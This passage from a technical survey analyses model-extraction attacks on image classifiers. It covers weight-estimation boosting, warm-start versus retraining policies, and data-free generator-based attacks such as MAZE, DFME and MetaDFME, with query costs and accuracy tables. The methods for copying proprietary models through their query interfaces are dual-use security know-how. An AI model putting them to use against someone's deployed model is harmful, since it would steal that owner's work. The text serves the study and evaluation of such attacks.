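Atli and colleagues found that pretrained targets were easier to copy than targets trained from scratch. All their surrogates were pretrained, so the result may be explained by both models starting from pretrained weights. Pretrained targets also tend to be more accurate, which makes them easier to copy regardless of how the surrogate starts. Juuti and colleagues note that when both models start from ImageNet classifiers, the attack benefits from the correlation between the two models. In their own experiments, they trained both models from scratch.

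A more serious problem arises when the pretraining data include some of the target's training examples. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack by Zhang and colleagues that did much worse without pretrained weights. The pretraining data overlapped with the target's training set, so the surrogate had learned from some of the target's examples before the attacker sent any queries. A real attacker could have this advantage if the owner trained on public data, but not if the dataset was private. Researchers could measure the effect by removing the shared images, pretraining again and repeating the attack.

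The attacker's query images can overlap with the pretraining data too. CINIC-10 consists largely of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so Oliynyk and colleagues' ResNet surrogates may have been pretrained on some of the same photographs, with correct labels.

Most papers don't give enough information to check for such effects. *I Stolenly Swear* covers 47 attacks on image classifiers, but only 18 of the papers report the surrogate's starting weights: 9 train from scratch, 7 use pretrained weights and 2 try both. Only 7 papers report this for the target. *I Stolenly Swear* recommends reporting whether the target, the surrogate and any supporting model are pretrained, and on which dataset.

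### Estimating the target's weights

ImageNet weights come from a different task. MEBooster, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, tries to start the surrogate close to the target's own trained weights. It adds several steps to an existing attack:

1. Query the target on specially made inputs. For a convolutional network, these are images that are blank except for small patches of random values in the corners.
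2. Estimate the directions of the target's first-layer weights from its answers.
3. Make each layer of the surrogate five times as wide as the target's. Put in the estimated weights, rescaled as in He initialisation.
4. Run the existing attack.
5. Fine-tune the surrogate on all the stored answers, including early ones that the attack may have stopped using.

The second step relies on a result called Stein's lemma. Let *p(x)* be the probability density of the inputs and $S(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$. Then, for a target *f*,

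$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,S(x)^{\top}\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x)\big] = A W_1$$

where $W_1$ holds the target's first-layer weights and *A* is an unknown matrix. If the input values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, *S(x)* is just −*x*. The attacker then only has to multiply each output by each input value and average over the queries. The result shows how strongly, on average, each input value affects each output.

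All these effects pass through the first layer, so every row of *M* is a weighted sum of first-layer weight vectors. To recover these vectors, the attacker uses sparse dictionary learning, which searches for vectors with many zeros that could have produced *M*.

MEBooster requires that the target return probabilities and that the attacker know at least the target's architecture family. Estimating a deeper layer also requires having the layers below it, which the attacker may have if the owner used public pretrained ones. In theory, enough queries will let the surrogate's units match the target's, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with depth, so this is no practical guarantee for an 18-layer network.

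The estimates are rough. For LeNet-5, they were about 16% closer to the target's first-layer weights than random vectors were. The improvement was 6% for ResNet-18 and only 1% to 2% for text classifiers. One likely reason is that *M* has one row per class. With ten classes, it can't determine all sixteen filters in the first layer of the ResNet-18.

Xiao and colleagues added MEBooster to ActiveThief and to two attacks that generate their own images, DFME and MAZE. The table shows agreement with a ResNet-18 target trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

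| Attack | Unmodified | Estimated weights only | Extra width only | Full MEBooster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 91.35% | 91.72% | 97.92% | 98.99% |
| MAZE | 68.82% | 70.84% | 71.58% | 82.54% |
| ActiveThief | 83.54% | 84.07% | 87.34% | 87.86% |

The estimated weights alone added only 0.4 to 2.0 points. For DFME and ActiveThief, most of the improvement came from extra width, while for MAZE, the final fine-tuning contributed 7.3 points. For ActiveThief, estimating the weights took 20,000 queries on top of the 50,000 used by the unmodified attack. An attacker might gain more than half a point by using those extra queries on ordinary photographs instead.

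The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 58.10 points in image classification, but that figure comes from a classifier of news articles, where MAZE's agreement rose from 34.83% to 92.93%. The largest gain on images was 35.69 points, for DFME on Fashion-MNIST. In the news experiment, the estimated weights alone raised agreement to 85.62%, although they were only 1% closer to the target's weights than random ones were. Such a small difference can hardly explain a 51-point gain. The unmodified attack may have been training badly for some other reason, such as poorly scaled starting weights, which the rescaling step would have fixed.

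Xiao and colleagues compared three ways to enlarge a ResNet-18 surrogate, all using roughly similar amounts of memory. With DFME, tripling the width gave 97.83% agreement, combining three separate networks gave 92.15%, and using the deeper ResNet-50 gave 82.80%, which is worse than the original ResNet-18. Widening adds capacity but keeps the target's arrangement of layers, so an attacker may be able to match the target's architecture and still benefit from a larger surrogate. However, the full method increased DFME's computing time on CIFAR-10 from about 3 hours to 43 hours.

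## Retraining from scratch or continuing between rounds

An attacker who queries in rounds has to choose starting weights for every training run. They can return to random weights saved at the beginning of the attack, draw new random weights, or continue from the previous round's weights (a warm start). The choice affects the surrogate's quality, the computing time and which inputs the attacker queries next. It also affects how much a reader can learn from comparing scores between rounds.

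### Three policies in pseudocode

In the pseudocode below, `D` holds the labelled inputs, `w` holds the surrogate's weights, and `opt` is the optimiser, which updates the weights. The first pass through each loop uses the starting samples.

An attacker who always returns to the same saved weights does this:

```
w0 = random_weights()
for each round:
    add the new labelled inputs to D
    w = copy(w0)
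    opt = new_optimiser()
    w = train(w, opt, D)
```

To draw new random weights, they move the first line into the loop:

```
for each round:
    add the new labelled inputs to D
    w = random_weights()
    opt = new_optimiser()
    w = train(w, opt, D)
```

With a warm start, they set random weights once and never go back to them:

```
w = random_weights()
opt = new_optimiser()
for each round:
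    add the new labelled inputs to D
    w = train(w, opt, D)
```

To start every round from the same weights, the attacker has to reset the random seed to the same value before each round or reload a saved copy of the initial weights. If the attacker sets the seed only once, at the start of the attack, each round starts from different weights, though rerunning the attack reproduces the same sequence.

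A warm start also raises the question of what to do with the optimiser's memory. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient (how strongly the loss responds to that weight) and another, *v*, of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by roughly the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. By the end of a run the gradients are usually small, so both averages are small too. When new inputs bring larger gradients, *m* catches up much faster than *v*, because Adam's default settings replace 10% of *m* but only 0.1% of *v* at each update. If the old gradients were negligible and the new gradient is a constant *g*, the first update is

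$$\frac{0.1\,g}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.2$$

times the learning rate, and the updates peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps. A new optimiser would start at 1, because Adam corrects for averages that begin at zero. So two attackers who both use warm starts can train quite differently depending on whether they reset the optimiser.

Resetting the optimizer seems to be common in research on warm starts. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) resets Adam whenever new data arrives, as does the warm-start experiment in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025). The learning-rate schedule needs the same attention, because a warm start that continues the schedule would hardly change the weights if the rate has already fallen very low, as it does in Jindal and colleagues' attack.

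### What published attacks do

Most of the iterative attacks below retrain from scratch, but the descriptions often leave out whether the random weights are the same each time.

| Attack | Description | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | "from scratch" in every round | random weights, same or new unclear |
| Pal and colleagues, 2019 preprint | "the same random initialization" in every round | saved weights |
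| Pal and colleagues, 2020 conference paper | "from scratch in each iteration" | random weights, same or new unclear |
| Juuti and colleagues | pseudocode sets random weights once, before the loop | unclear |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, 2025 | "from scratch" after each round | saved ImageNet weights for ResNets, probably |
| *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, 2026 | continues from the previous round | warm start |

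The two versions of ActiveThief almost certainly describe the same experiments, because Pal and colleagues report identical agreement scores in both for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, across every selection rule and all five query budgets. The conference paper's shorter wording therefore probably omits a detail rather than reflecting a change of method. But someone who reimplements the attack from the conference paper could easily draw new initial weights in each round, which would make comparisons between rounds noisier than in the original experiments.

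Juuti and colleagues' policy is harder to determine. Their pseudocode sets random weights before the loop, then calls the training routine in every round. Read literally, this is a warm start. Their pseudocode for hyperparameter search supports this reading, because it does set random weights before each training run.

However, pseudocode for this kind of attack is often imprecise about starting weights. Oliynyk and colleagues also pass the existing surrogate to the training routine in every round, yet they write that they train from scratch. Papernot and colleagues describe a restart in their text but don't show one in their pseudocode. Juuti and colleagues meant their pseudocode to cover both their own attack and Papernot and colleagues' attack, so it can't be a reliable guide to either. They offer to share their attack code on request, and that code would settle whether their attack retrains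 from scratch or continues between rounds.

"From scratch" is ambiguous for Oliynyk and colleagues' ResNet surrogates, which start from ImageNet weights. It presumably means the surrogates return to those weights after each round. In that case, every round starts from the same weights, except possibly those in the new last layer.

### Comparing one round with the next

Suppose a surrogate's agreement with the target rises from 72% to 74% after another 1,400 queries. If the attacker retrained from scratch, the rise reflects the added data and training noise. With a fixed number of epochs, it also reflects the extra weight updates that come with more data. If the attacker instead continued from the previous round's weights, the rise could also come from further training on the old answers, and it may depend on the order in which the answers arrived.

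How much extra training a warm start adds depends on how quickly the training set grows. Papernot and colleagues train for ten epochs per round, starting with 100 images and doubling the set each round up to 6,400. They retrain from scratch each time, so the final surrogate has processed 64,000 images, counting repeats. With warm starts, it would have processed 127,000, training on the starting images for 70 epochs and on the newest for only 10.

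ActiveThief's store grows by the same amount each round, so earlier rounds make up a larger share of the total. With 20,000 queries and a fixed number of epochs per round, the factor would be about six.

An attacker who prefers warm starts can measure how much of the surrogate's improvement comes from the new answers rather than from extra training. After each round, they also continue training a copy of the old surrogate on only the old answers, for the same number of weight updates. If both surrogates improve equally, the new answers did not contribute to the improvement. The comparison needs no extra queries if the attacker already has a validation split.

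The choice between retraining and continuing also determines whether a one-shot baseline is fair. Pal and colleagues train their random-image baseline only once, which is reasonable when every round restarts from random weights, because the final surrogate inherits no weights from earlier ones. With warm starts, surrogates trained using the other selection rules would have had many more training runs than the random baseline.

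### How shared starting weights could reduce noise

Let *A* and *B* be the surrogate's agreement after two successive rounds. If a researcher repeats the attack many times, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

If both scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point, their covariance equals their correlation *ρ*, and the variance of the difference is 2 − 2*ρ*. The last column of the table shows how many repetitions are needed to reduce the standard error of the average difference to half a point.

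| Correlation | Variance of difference | Standard deviation | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.41 points | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 point | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.63 points | 2 |

If a surrogate's scores in two rounds are uncorrelated, the difference between them is noisier than either score alone. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance of that difference to a fifth of what it would be without correlation, but a one-point improvement in a single attack is still only 1.6 standard deviations, which is weak evidence that the new data helped.

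Starting both rounds from the same saved weights could raise the correlation between their results. If the weights happen to suit the task, they help in both rounds, and the advantage partly cancels out in the difference between the results. But the correlation may not be high, because the runs drift apart as soon as they train on different data or in a different batch order, and little of the shared start may remain after thousands of updates.

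The correlation therefore has to be measured. A researcher could store the answers from two successive rounds, draw 20 sets of random weights, and train one surrogate on each round's data from each set. They could then compare how much the difference between the two surrogates' scores varies when they share starting weights and when they don't. If the variation is about the same, saving the starting weights has no benefit. The stored answers need to stay fixed because a lucky choice of starting samples can also make scores in successive rounds rise and fall together.

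Results from a single set of saved starting weights hold only for that initialisation. An unlucky draw could lower the scores in every round and still produce a smooth, convincing curve. Repeating the whole attack with several initialisations, and starting every round of a repetition from the same one, avoids this problem and keeps any reduction in noise from reusing the weights.

Warm starts may also produce a high correlation, since each surrogate starts from the previous one's weights. The difference between rounds would then be less noisy but no easier to interpret, because it would still include the effect of extra training.

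### The warm-start generalisation gap

The best-known evidence against warm starts comes from ordinary image classification. Ash and Adams trained networks on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then compared continuing on the full dataset with training on it from new random weights. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on held-out images.

| Dataset | Optimiser | From scratch | Warm start | Loss from warm start |
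|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% | 4.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 18.2% | 15.5% | 2.7 points |
| SVHN | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% | 0.1 points |
| SVHN | SGD | 89.4% | 87.5% | 1.9 points |

The warm-started networks fitted their training images just as well, so an attacker who watched only the training loss would miss the problem. A simpler three-layer network lost 7.3 points on SVHN with Adam, while logistic regression lost at most 0.9 points on any dataset. Logistic regression can reach its lowest loss from any starting weights, so an earlier run can't leave it stuck in a worse solution.

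This result is surprising because pretraining on related data usually helps, as *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) points out. The amount of new data seems to matter. When Ash and Adams also pretrained networks on one dataset and then trained them on another, pretraining often helped if the second dataset was small, but starting from random weights frequently worked better once the second dataset was large enough. The extraction results fit this pattern only loosely, since Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained surrogates kept a small advantage even with 45,000 queries.

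Ash and Adams tried several ways to close the gap:

- Switching to the full dataset earlier did not solve the problem. A few epochs on the first half were enough to lower the final accuracy.
- Weight penalties and two other forms of regularisation raised accuracy, but networks trained from scratch with the same regularisation still did better.
- Some combinations of learning rate and batch size did close the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights bore little resemblance to the weights they had started from, so the networks had apparently forgotten most of the first phase.

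In the experiment closest to an extraction attack, a ResNet-18 received CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and was trained to convergence after each addition. Over five runs, warm starts took much less time than retraining from scratch, but their accuracy fell further behind as more data arrived.

The images in those batches were chosen at random, whereas many extraction attackers use the surrogate to choose theirs. ActiveThief takes its selection rules from active learning, a field that studies this kind of choice. Ash and Adams report that researchers in deep active learning commonly retrain from scratch after every selection, and that popular active learning code does the same. This common practice doesn't show how large the gap is when a model selects its own training data.

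### Shrinking the old weights

Ash and Adams found that new images produce much larger gradients than images the network has already learned, so the two sets pull on the weights very unevenly. Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, is a compromise between a warm start and new random weights. Before each round, every weight becomes

$$\theta_t^{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{t-1} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

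where $\theta_{t-1}$ is the weight from the end of the previous round, λ lies between 0 and 1, and *p* is a little random noise. With λ = 1 and no noise this is a warm start, and with λ = 0 it is a new random initialisation.

Shrinking makes the network less confident without necessarily changing its answers. In a simple network with *L* layers, ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and no constant terms or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by $\lambda^L$, so the highest score stays the highest. With three layers and λ = 0.6, a lead of 5 between two classes shrinks to 1.08, and the probability of the leading class falls from 99.3% to about 75%. The loss on old images rises, so they produce larger gradients and have more influence relative to the new ones.

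With λ = 0.6 and a small amount of noise, the network in the 1,000-image experiment matched the accuracy of one trained from scratch and took much less time to train. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy. An extraction attacker could use the same method without extra queries, but would have to choose λ using validation data. Researchers are still developing partial resets like this, including *FIRE* (2026).

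### Later work on the gap

Too little training in the second phase probably does not explain the whole gap. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) controls for this by training on smaller first subsets for proportionally more epochs. For instance, a network that starts with 10% of the data trains on it for 1,000 epochs and then on the full dataset for 100, so both phases have the same number of weight updates.

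Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, attribute much of the problem to updates that have become too small relative to the weights. Many networks give nearly the same output when all the weights in a layer grow by the same factor, because normalisation layers cancel out the change. For such a network with learning rate η and weights of overall size ‖θ‖, the effective learning rate is

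$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \text{ for Adam}$$

If the weights double in size during the first phase, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter with gradient descent and to half with Adam, even if the attacker keeps η constant. The network can then fit new images without revising much of what it learned from the old ones.

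Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it for another 70, with five random seeds. When they kept the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, final test accuracy was the same whichever fraction the network had started with. Raising the learning rate while letting the weights grow did not work as well. The experiment shows that a warm start can reach good accuracy, but not that it saves time, because the second phase was as long as the first.

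*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* challenges this finding more directly. It argues that earlier experiments left out standard parts of training such as data augmentation, the use of slightly altered copies of the training images. With standard training, it finds no loss of generalisation from warm starts, whether the network begins from random or pretrained weights. Ash and Adams used neither data augmentation nor learning-rate schedules, and their 78.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low for a ResNet-18. The gap may therefore come from the way they trained their networks rather than from warm starts in general.

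Some extraction attacks train their surrogates in much the same way. ActiveThief uses Adam with the same learning rate as Ash and Adams, 0.001, and Pal and colleagues describe neither augmentation nor a schedule. If warm starts lowered such an attack's result on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points, that would be more than twice the 1.5-point advantage that ActiveThief's best selection rule had over random images with 30,000 queries. A researcher who compared a warm-started attack with one trained from scratch could then mistake the effect of training for the effect of query selection.

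Augmentation may close the gap in extraction too, but it gives each altered image the target's label for the original. That's safe for a slightly shifted photograph of a cat. But the target's answer to an unrelated photograph may depend on small details, so the target might label the altered copy differently.

Warm starts could even help when each training run is very short. Papernot and colleagues' early surrogates are probably undertrained, and carrying their weights forward would give later surrogates training they otherwise lack. The extraction literature doesn't seem to contain a direct comparison of the three policies. A researcher could run one by retraining round by round under each policy, using the stored answers from an earlier attack.

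### Computing costs

Saved and new random weights cost the same to train from. If the attacker trains for *E* epochs in each round, with $n_i$ labelled inputs in round *i* and batches of *b*, the number of weight updates over the whole attack is about

$$\frac{E}{b}\sum_i n_i$$

With 20,000 queries, 200 epochs per run and batches of 150, ActiveThief makes 132,000 updates if it retrains from scratch each round. If warm starts let the attacker cut every run after the first to 40 epochs, the total would fall to about 28,500. That would be about a third more than the 21,300 updates a one-shot attack would need to train once on the final 16,000 images.

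A warm start reduces computation only if it shortens the training runs. An attacker who trains for ten epochs in every round, whatever the starting weights, does the same amount of training with a warm start as without one. Early stopping can also limit the reduction. With ActiveThief's patience of 100 epochs, even a run that never improves on its first score lasts about 100 epochs, so the ten later runs would take at least 64,700 updates in total.

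Retraining from scratch is less wasteful when the training set doubles each round, so the attacker gains less from warm starts. All the earlier training sets together are slightly smaller than the last one, so at a fixed number of epochs the whole attack takes only about twice as many updates as the final round.

### Effects on the next queries

Two surrogates can agree with the target equally often and still be uncertain about different images. ActiveThief ranks its pool of photographs by the surrogate's outputs, so the choice of starting weights for each round affects which images it queries, and the differences accumulate over the rounds. Returning to the same saved weights might make the surrogate repeatedly miss the same kinds of images. New random weights would vary which images it misses but make comparisons between rounds noisier.

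The effect is easiest to see in Papernot and colleagues' attack, which makes new images by shifting the pixels of every stored image in a direction calculated from the surrogate. If the surrogate didn't change between rounds, the attacker would turn image $x_0$ into $x_1$ in the first round. In the second, they would turn $x_0$ into $x_1$ again, and $x_1$ into $x_2$. After six rounds, the store would hold 64 images for each starting sample, but at most 7 of them would be distinct.

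Juuti and colleagues warn that new images begin to overlap if the surrogate changes too little between rounds. They suspect that the limits of this way of generating images explain why agreement on uniformly random inputs stopped rising after the sixth round, at 6,400 samples. Warm starts could make the overlap worse, especially with a low learning rate, because successive surrogates would be more alike. Starting each round from new random weights should reduce it, since even two surrogates trained on the same data would tend to shift some pixels in different directions.

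The attacker can also change how they make the images. Juuti and colleagues push each image towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps, which avoids much of the repetition. On GTSRB, this raised agreement by 11.2 points and the transferability of targeted adversarial examples by 17.0 points over the original method, with about 110,000 queries in each case. Small steps alone raised agreement by 5.6 points.

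The choice between warm starts and retraining from scratch affects both how the surrogate is trained and which data the attacker collects. To separate these effects, a researcher could run one attack under each policy, store the queries and answers from both, and then train a surrogate on each stored sequence under each policy, without querying the target again. Comparing surrogates trained on the same sequence would show the effect of the training policy, and comparing surrogates trained under the same policy on different sequences would show the effect of the queries.

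## Surrogates trained together with a query generator

Attackers who have no suitable images to send to the target can use data-free extraction. They train the surrogate in alternation with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. These images don't have to look like anything, because the target labels them like any other input and the surrogate learns from the labels. Rosenthal and colleagues found that their generated images bore no visual resemblance to the target's training images.

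### One training cycle

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, described one of the first attacks of this type. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. Feed random numbers *z* to the generator *G* to make a batch of images.
2. Query the target on them and compare its probabilities with the surrogate's.
3. Adjust the generator's weights so that the two models disagree more.
4. Make new images with the adjusted generator and query the target on them.
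5. Adjust the surrogate's weights so that it agrees more with the target.

The next cycle continues with the current weights of both networks. The two objectives are the same quantity with opposite signs:

$$L_{\text{surrogate}} = D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,\hat{f}_\theta(x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{generator}} = -D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,\hat{f}_\theta(x)\big), \qquad x = G(z)$$

Here $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For the surrogate, minimising it is equivalent to minimising the soft-label cross-entropy.

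Step 3 is difficult because the attacker has to know how the disagreement *L* would change if each pixel changed, and that depends on the target's hidden weights. Kariyappa and colleagues estimate it by nudging the image a tiny distance *ε* in a random direction *u* and querying the target again. With *d* pixel values and *m* random directions, the estimate is

$$\hat{\nabla}_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

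This takes *m* + 1 queries per image. With ten directions, batches of 128 images, one generator update and five surrogate updates, a cycle uses 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. More than two thirds of them go to training the generator.

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) estimated the gradient from a single direction. This estimate is very rough, but it still points towards more disagreement. Their surrogate reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. They also replaced the KL divergence with the sum of absolute differences between the two models' raw scores, which raised final accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%. They attribute this to the KL divergence's gradients, which become very small as the surrogate approaches the target and leave the generator with little to learn from.

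*CaBaGe* (2024) points out that this way of estimating gradients needs many queries and works badly with hard labels. A tiny change to an image rarely changes the target's top class, so it reveals almost nothing. Rosenthal and colleagues avoid the problem by training two surrogates on the same images, starting from different random weights, and adjusting the generator to make them disagree. If the surrogates give different answers, at least one must disagree with the target. The attacker owns both networks and can calculate the gradients exactly, so every query goes to training the surrogates. Both surrogates could still settle on the same wrong answer, which Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge but did not see happen.

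### Training without a fixed dataset

Most of the usual training practices assume a stored set of labelled inputs. A data-free attack generates new images in every cycle, so it has no epochs in the ordinary sense. Truong and colleagues instead tie the learning rate to the length of the attack, starting at 0.1 and multiplying by 0.3 after 10%, 30% and 50% of training. The attacker therefore has to fix the query budget in advance. With 20 million queries, their surrogate trains once on each of about 14 million images.

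The kinds of images also change as the surrogate learns, because the two models come to disagree on different inputs. The surrogate keeps its weights from one cycle to the next, so each cycle is in effect a warm start. As a result, it can lose what it learned from earlier images, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Binici, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay*, give an example from data-free distillation, in which engineers compress a network without its training data but with full access to its internals. Over 100 epochs, each a round of generating images and training on them, the smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at epoch 8 and then declined. Binici and colleagues point out that earlier papers tracked accuracy on real validation images and reported the highest value. Someone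 without real images couldn't have found that peak.

An attacker without real images could hold back some generated images to validate the surrogate, but the scores would be hard to interpret. The generator is trained to make images that are hard for the current surrogate, so a falling score may only mean that the generator has improved. Images held back from many different training cycles would better show whether the surrogate has forgotten what it learned earlier. Even then, a surrogate that closely agrees with the target model on generated images may not do so on real photographs.

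### Replay

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, or training again on stored images and answers. In each cycle of their attack, Kariyappa and colleagues update the surrogate five times on new images, then ten times on randomly chosen old ones. Replay uses no extra queries and raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average. They attribute the gain to less forgetting, but replay also triples the number of surrogate updates, so the extra training may account for some of it.

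Rosenthal and colleagues' experiments suggest that extra training matters a lot. Their buffer holds only the most recent answers, and they train on three replayed batches for every new one. With 8 million queries and soft labels on CIFAR-10, shrinking the buffer from 1 million images to 50,000 lowered accuracy only from 93.36% to 93.06%. The smaller buffer holds less than 1% of the attack's images, so the surrogate could not keep revisiting early ones. Replaying three batches instead of one had a larger effect, raising accuracy from about 92.3% to 93.4%.

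In a full buffer of *s* images, with batches of *B*, an image stays for *s/B* cycles and is replayed 3*B/s* times per cycle on average. Each image is therefore replayed three times on average, whatever the buffer size. Buffer size determines how old the replayed images are, and the number of replayed batches determines how much training the surrogate gets from each answer.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (2021) stores previously generated images and reports that this takes extra storage and slows training. Binici and colleagues instead train another generator, which takes up only a few megabytes, to recreate earlier images. Their method is poorly suited to extraction attacks because it uses the larger network's internal activations and each recreated image would need a new label. Stored images already have labels,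 and a million images of CIFAR-10's size take up only about 3 GB at one byte per colour value.

### A more stable generator

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, try to reduce the changes in the images themselves. Their attack, MetaDFME, trains two surrogates in much the same way as Rosenthal and colleagues but changes how the generator learns:

1. Copy the generator and adjust the copy for two steps, so that the surrogates disagree more on its images.
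2. Move the original generator part of the way towards the copy.
3. Use the copy to make a batch of 256 images, query the target for hard labels and store the results in a buffer of up to 1 million.
4. Train each surrogate separately on the new images.
5. Train each surrogate on random batches from the buffer.

Up to constant factors, the generator's loss with two surrogates is

$$L_G = -\frac{1}{2NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\hat{f}_1(x_n)_k - \hat{f}_2(x_n)_k\big| + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{w}_k\log\bar{w}_k$$

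where *N* is the number of images in the batch, *K* the number of classes and $\bar{w}_k$ the average probability that the surrogates give to class *k* over the batch. The first term rewards disagreement. The second is lowest when all classes are equally common, which discourages the generator from making images of only a few classes. Each surrogate minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on the target's hard labels, for new and replayed images alike.

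If $\theta_G$ stands for the original generator's weights and $\hat{\theta}_G$ for the copy's, step 2 is

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \varepsilon\,(\hat{\theta}_G - \theta_G)$$

The copy adapts to the surrogates' latest disagreements. The original should retain what useful images have had in common over many cycles, and because the next copy starts from it, the images should change less from cycle to cycle.

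| In each cycle | Kariyappa and colleagues | Truong and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Generator updates | 1 | 1 | 2 on the copy, 1 on the original |
| Surrogate updates on new images | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Surrogate updates on stored images | 10 | none | number not given |
| Queries | 2,048 | 1,792 | 256 |
| Share of queries used to train surrogates | 31% | 71% | 100% |

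To show why stability matters, Nguyen and colleagues reran Rosenthal and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. An attacker who stopped after 7.4 million queries would have had a surrogate with 51.43% accuracy, compared with 74.10% after 8.8 million. The lower figure looks like an unusual dip, because the same attack averaged 73.40% between 5 and 7.5 million queries in their main results.

The table compares the two attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. The averages cover the last quarter of the query budget and are shown with 95% confidence intervals.

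| Dataset | Queries | Rosenthal's attack, average | MetaDFME, average | Rosenthal's attack, final | MetaDFME, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 80.85 ± 1.90% | 90.41 ± 0.17% | 79.96% | 90.26% |
| SVHN | 2 million | 95.22 ± 0.24% | 95.53 ± 0.08% | 95.40% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 80.94 ± 0.73% | 82.95 ± 0.35% | 81.82% | 85.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 46.47 ± 0.78% | 55.54 ± 0.18% | 50.21% | 56.42% |

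These intervals describe the average accuracy across checkpoints, not the accuracy of a single one. Nguyen and colleagues tested the surrogates every 200 cycles, which gives about 49 checkpoints per quarter on CIFAR-10. If they calculated the intervals in the usual way, the accuracy of individual checkpoints had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points with the older attack and 1.2 with MetaDFME. MetaDFME is clearly better, but it removes much less risk than the 51.43% example suggests.

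MetaDFME's larger advantage is that it learns faster. In the second quarter of the budget on CIFAR-10, its surrogates averaged 76.37%, compared with 61.20% for the older attack.

The 3.42-point gain in final accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less convincing because it depends on the number of adjustment steps for the copy. Nguyen and colleagues tried one, two and five steps, which gave 81.00%, 85.24% and 83.22%, and used two in their main experiments. With one step, MetaDFME would have finished slightly behind the older attack. An attacker without real images couldn't have chosen the number of steps this way.

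Nguyen and colleagues' rerun of the older attack also did worse than the original. Rosenthal and colleagues reported 87.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million queries and 62.04% on CIFAR-100 with 10 million, both higher than MetaDFME's results. One difference is that the original experiments, according to Nguyen and colleagues, scaled the target's images to match the generator's output range, while theirs did not. This may have lowered MetaDFME's accuracy too. MetaDFME did better than the older attack under the same conditions, but it hasn't beaten the best published results.

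### Last, best or averaged

Rosenthal and colleagues argue that, until someone finds a way to choose a checkpoint without real data, papers should report the final accuracy averaged over several runs, and they report their own results this way. Adding the two surrogates' probabilities raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.49 points over using one surrogate alone.

They also list the highest accuracy each run reached at any point. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the average maximum was 88.94%, about one point above the average final accuracy. In the other three settings, the difference was less than half a point. Keeping the last checkpoint therefore lost them very little accuracy, probably because they lower the learning rate after 40% and 80% of the budget. An attacker who plans the schedule around the budget will normally stop when the learning rate is low, not at a random moment as Nguyen and colleagues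 worry.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The last row is the attack with pre-generated images by Oliynyk and colleagues.

| Attack | Labels | Queries | Accuracy | Surrogate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and colleagues | soft | 30 million | 89.85% | last |
| Truong and colleagues | soft | 20 million | 88.1% | last |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | soft | 20 million | 94.02% | last, two combined, average of five runs |
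| Rosenthal and colleagues | hard | 8 million | 87.93% | last, two combined, average of five runs |
| Nguyen and colleagues | hard | 10 million | 85.24% | last, two surrogates |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | hard | 10,000 | 78.51% | after the last round |

### Millions of queries or ten thousand

Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000. At that rate, 10,000 queries would cost $50. The stated query budgets can also be too low. Truong and colleagues leave out the queries needed to tune their settings, although their early experiments suggested that accuracy is sensitive to those settings.

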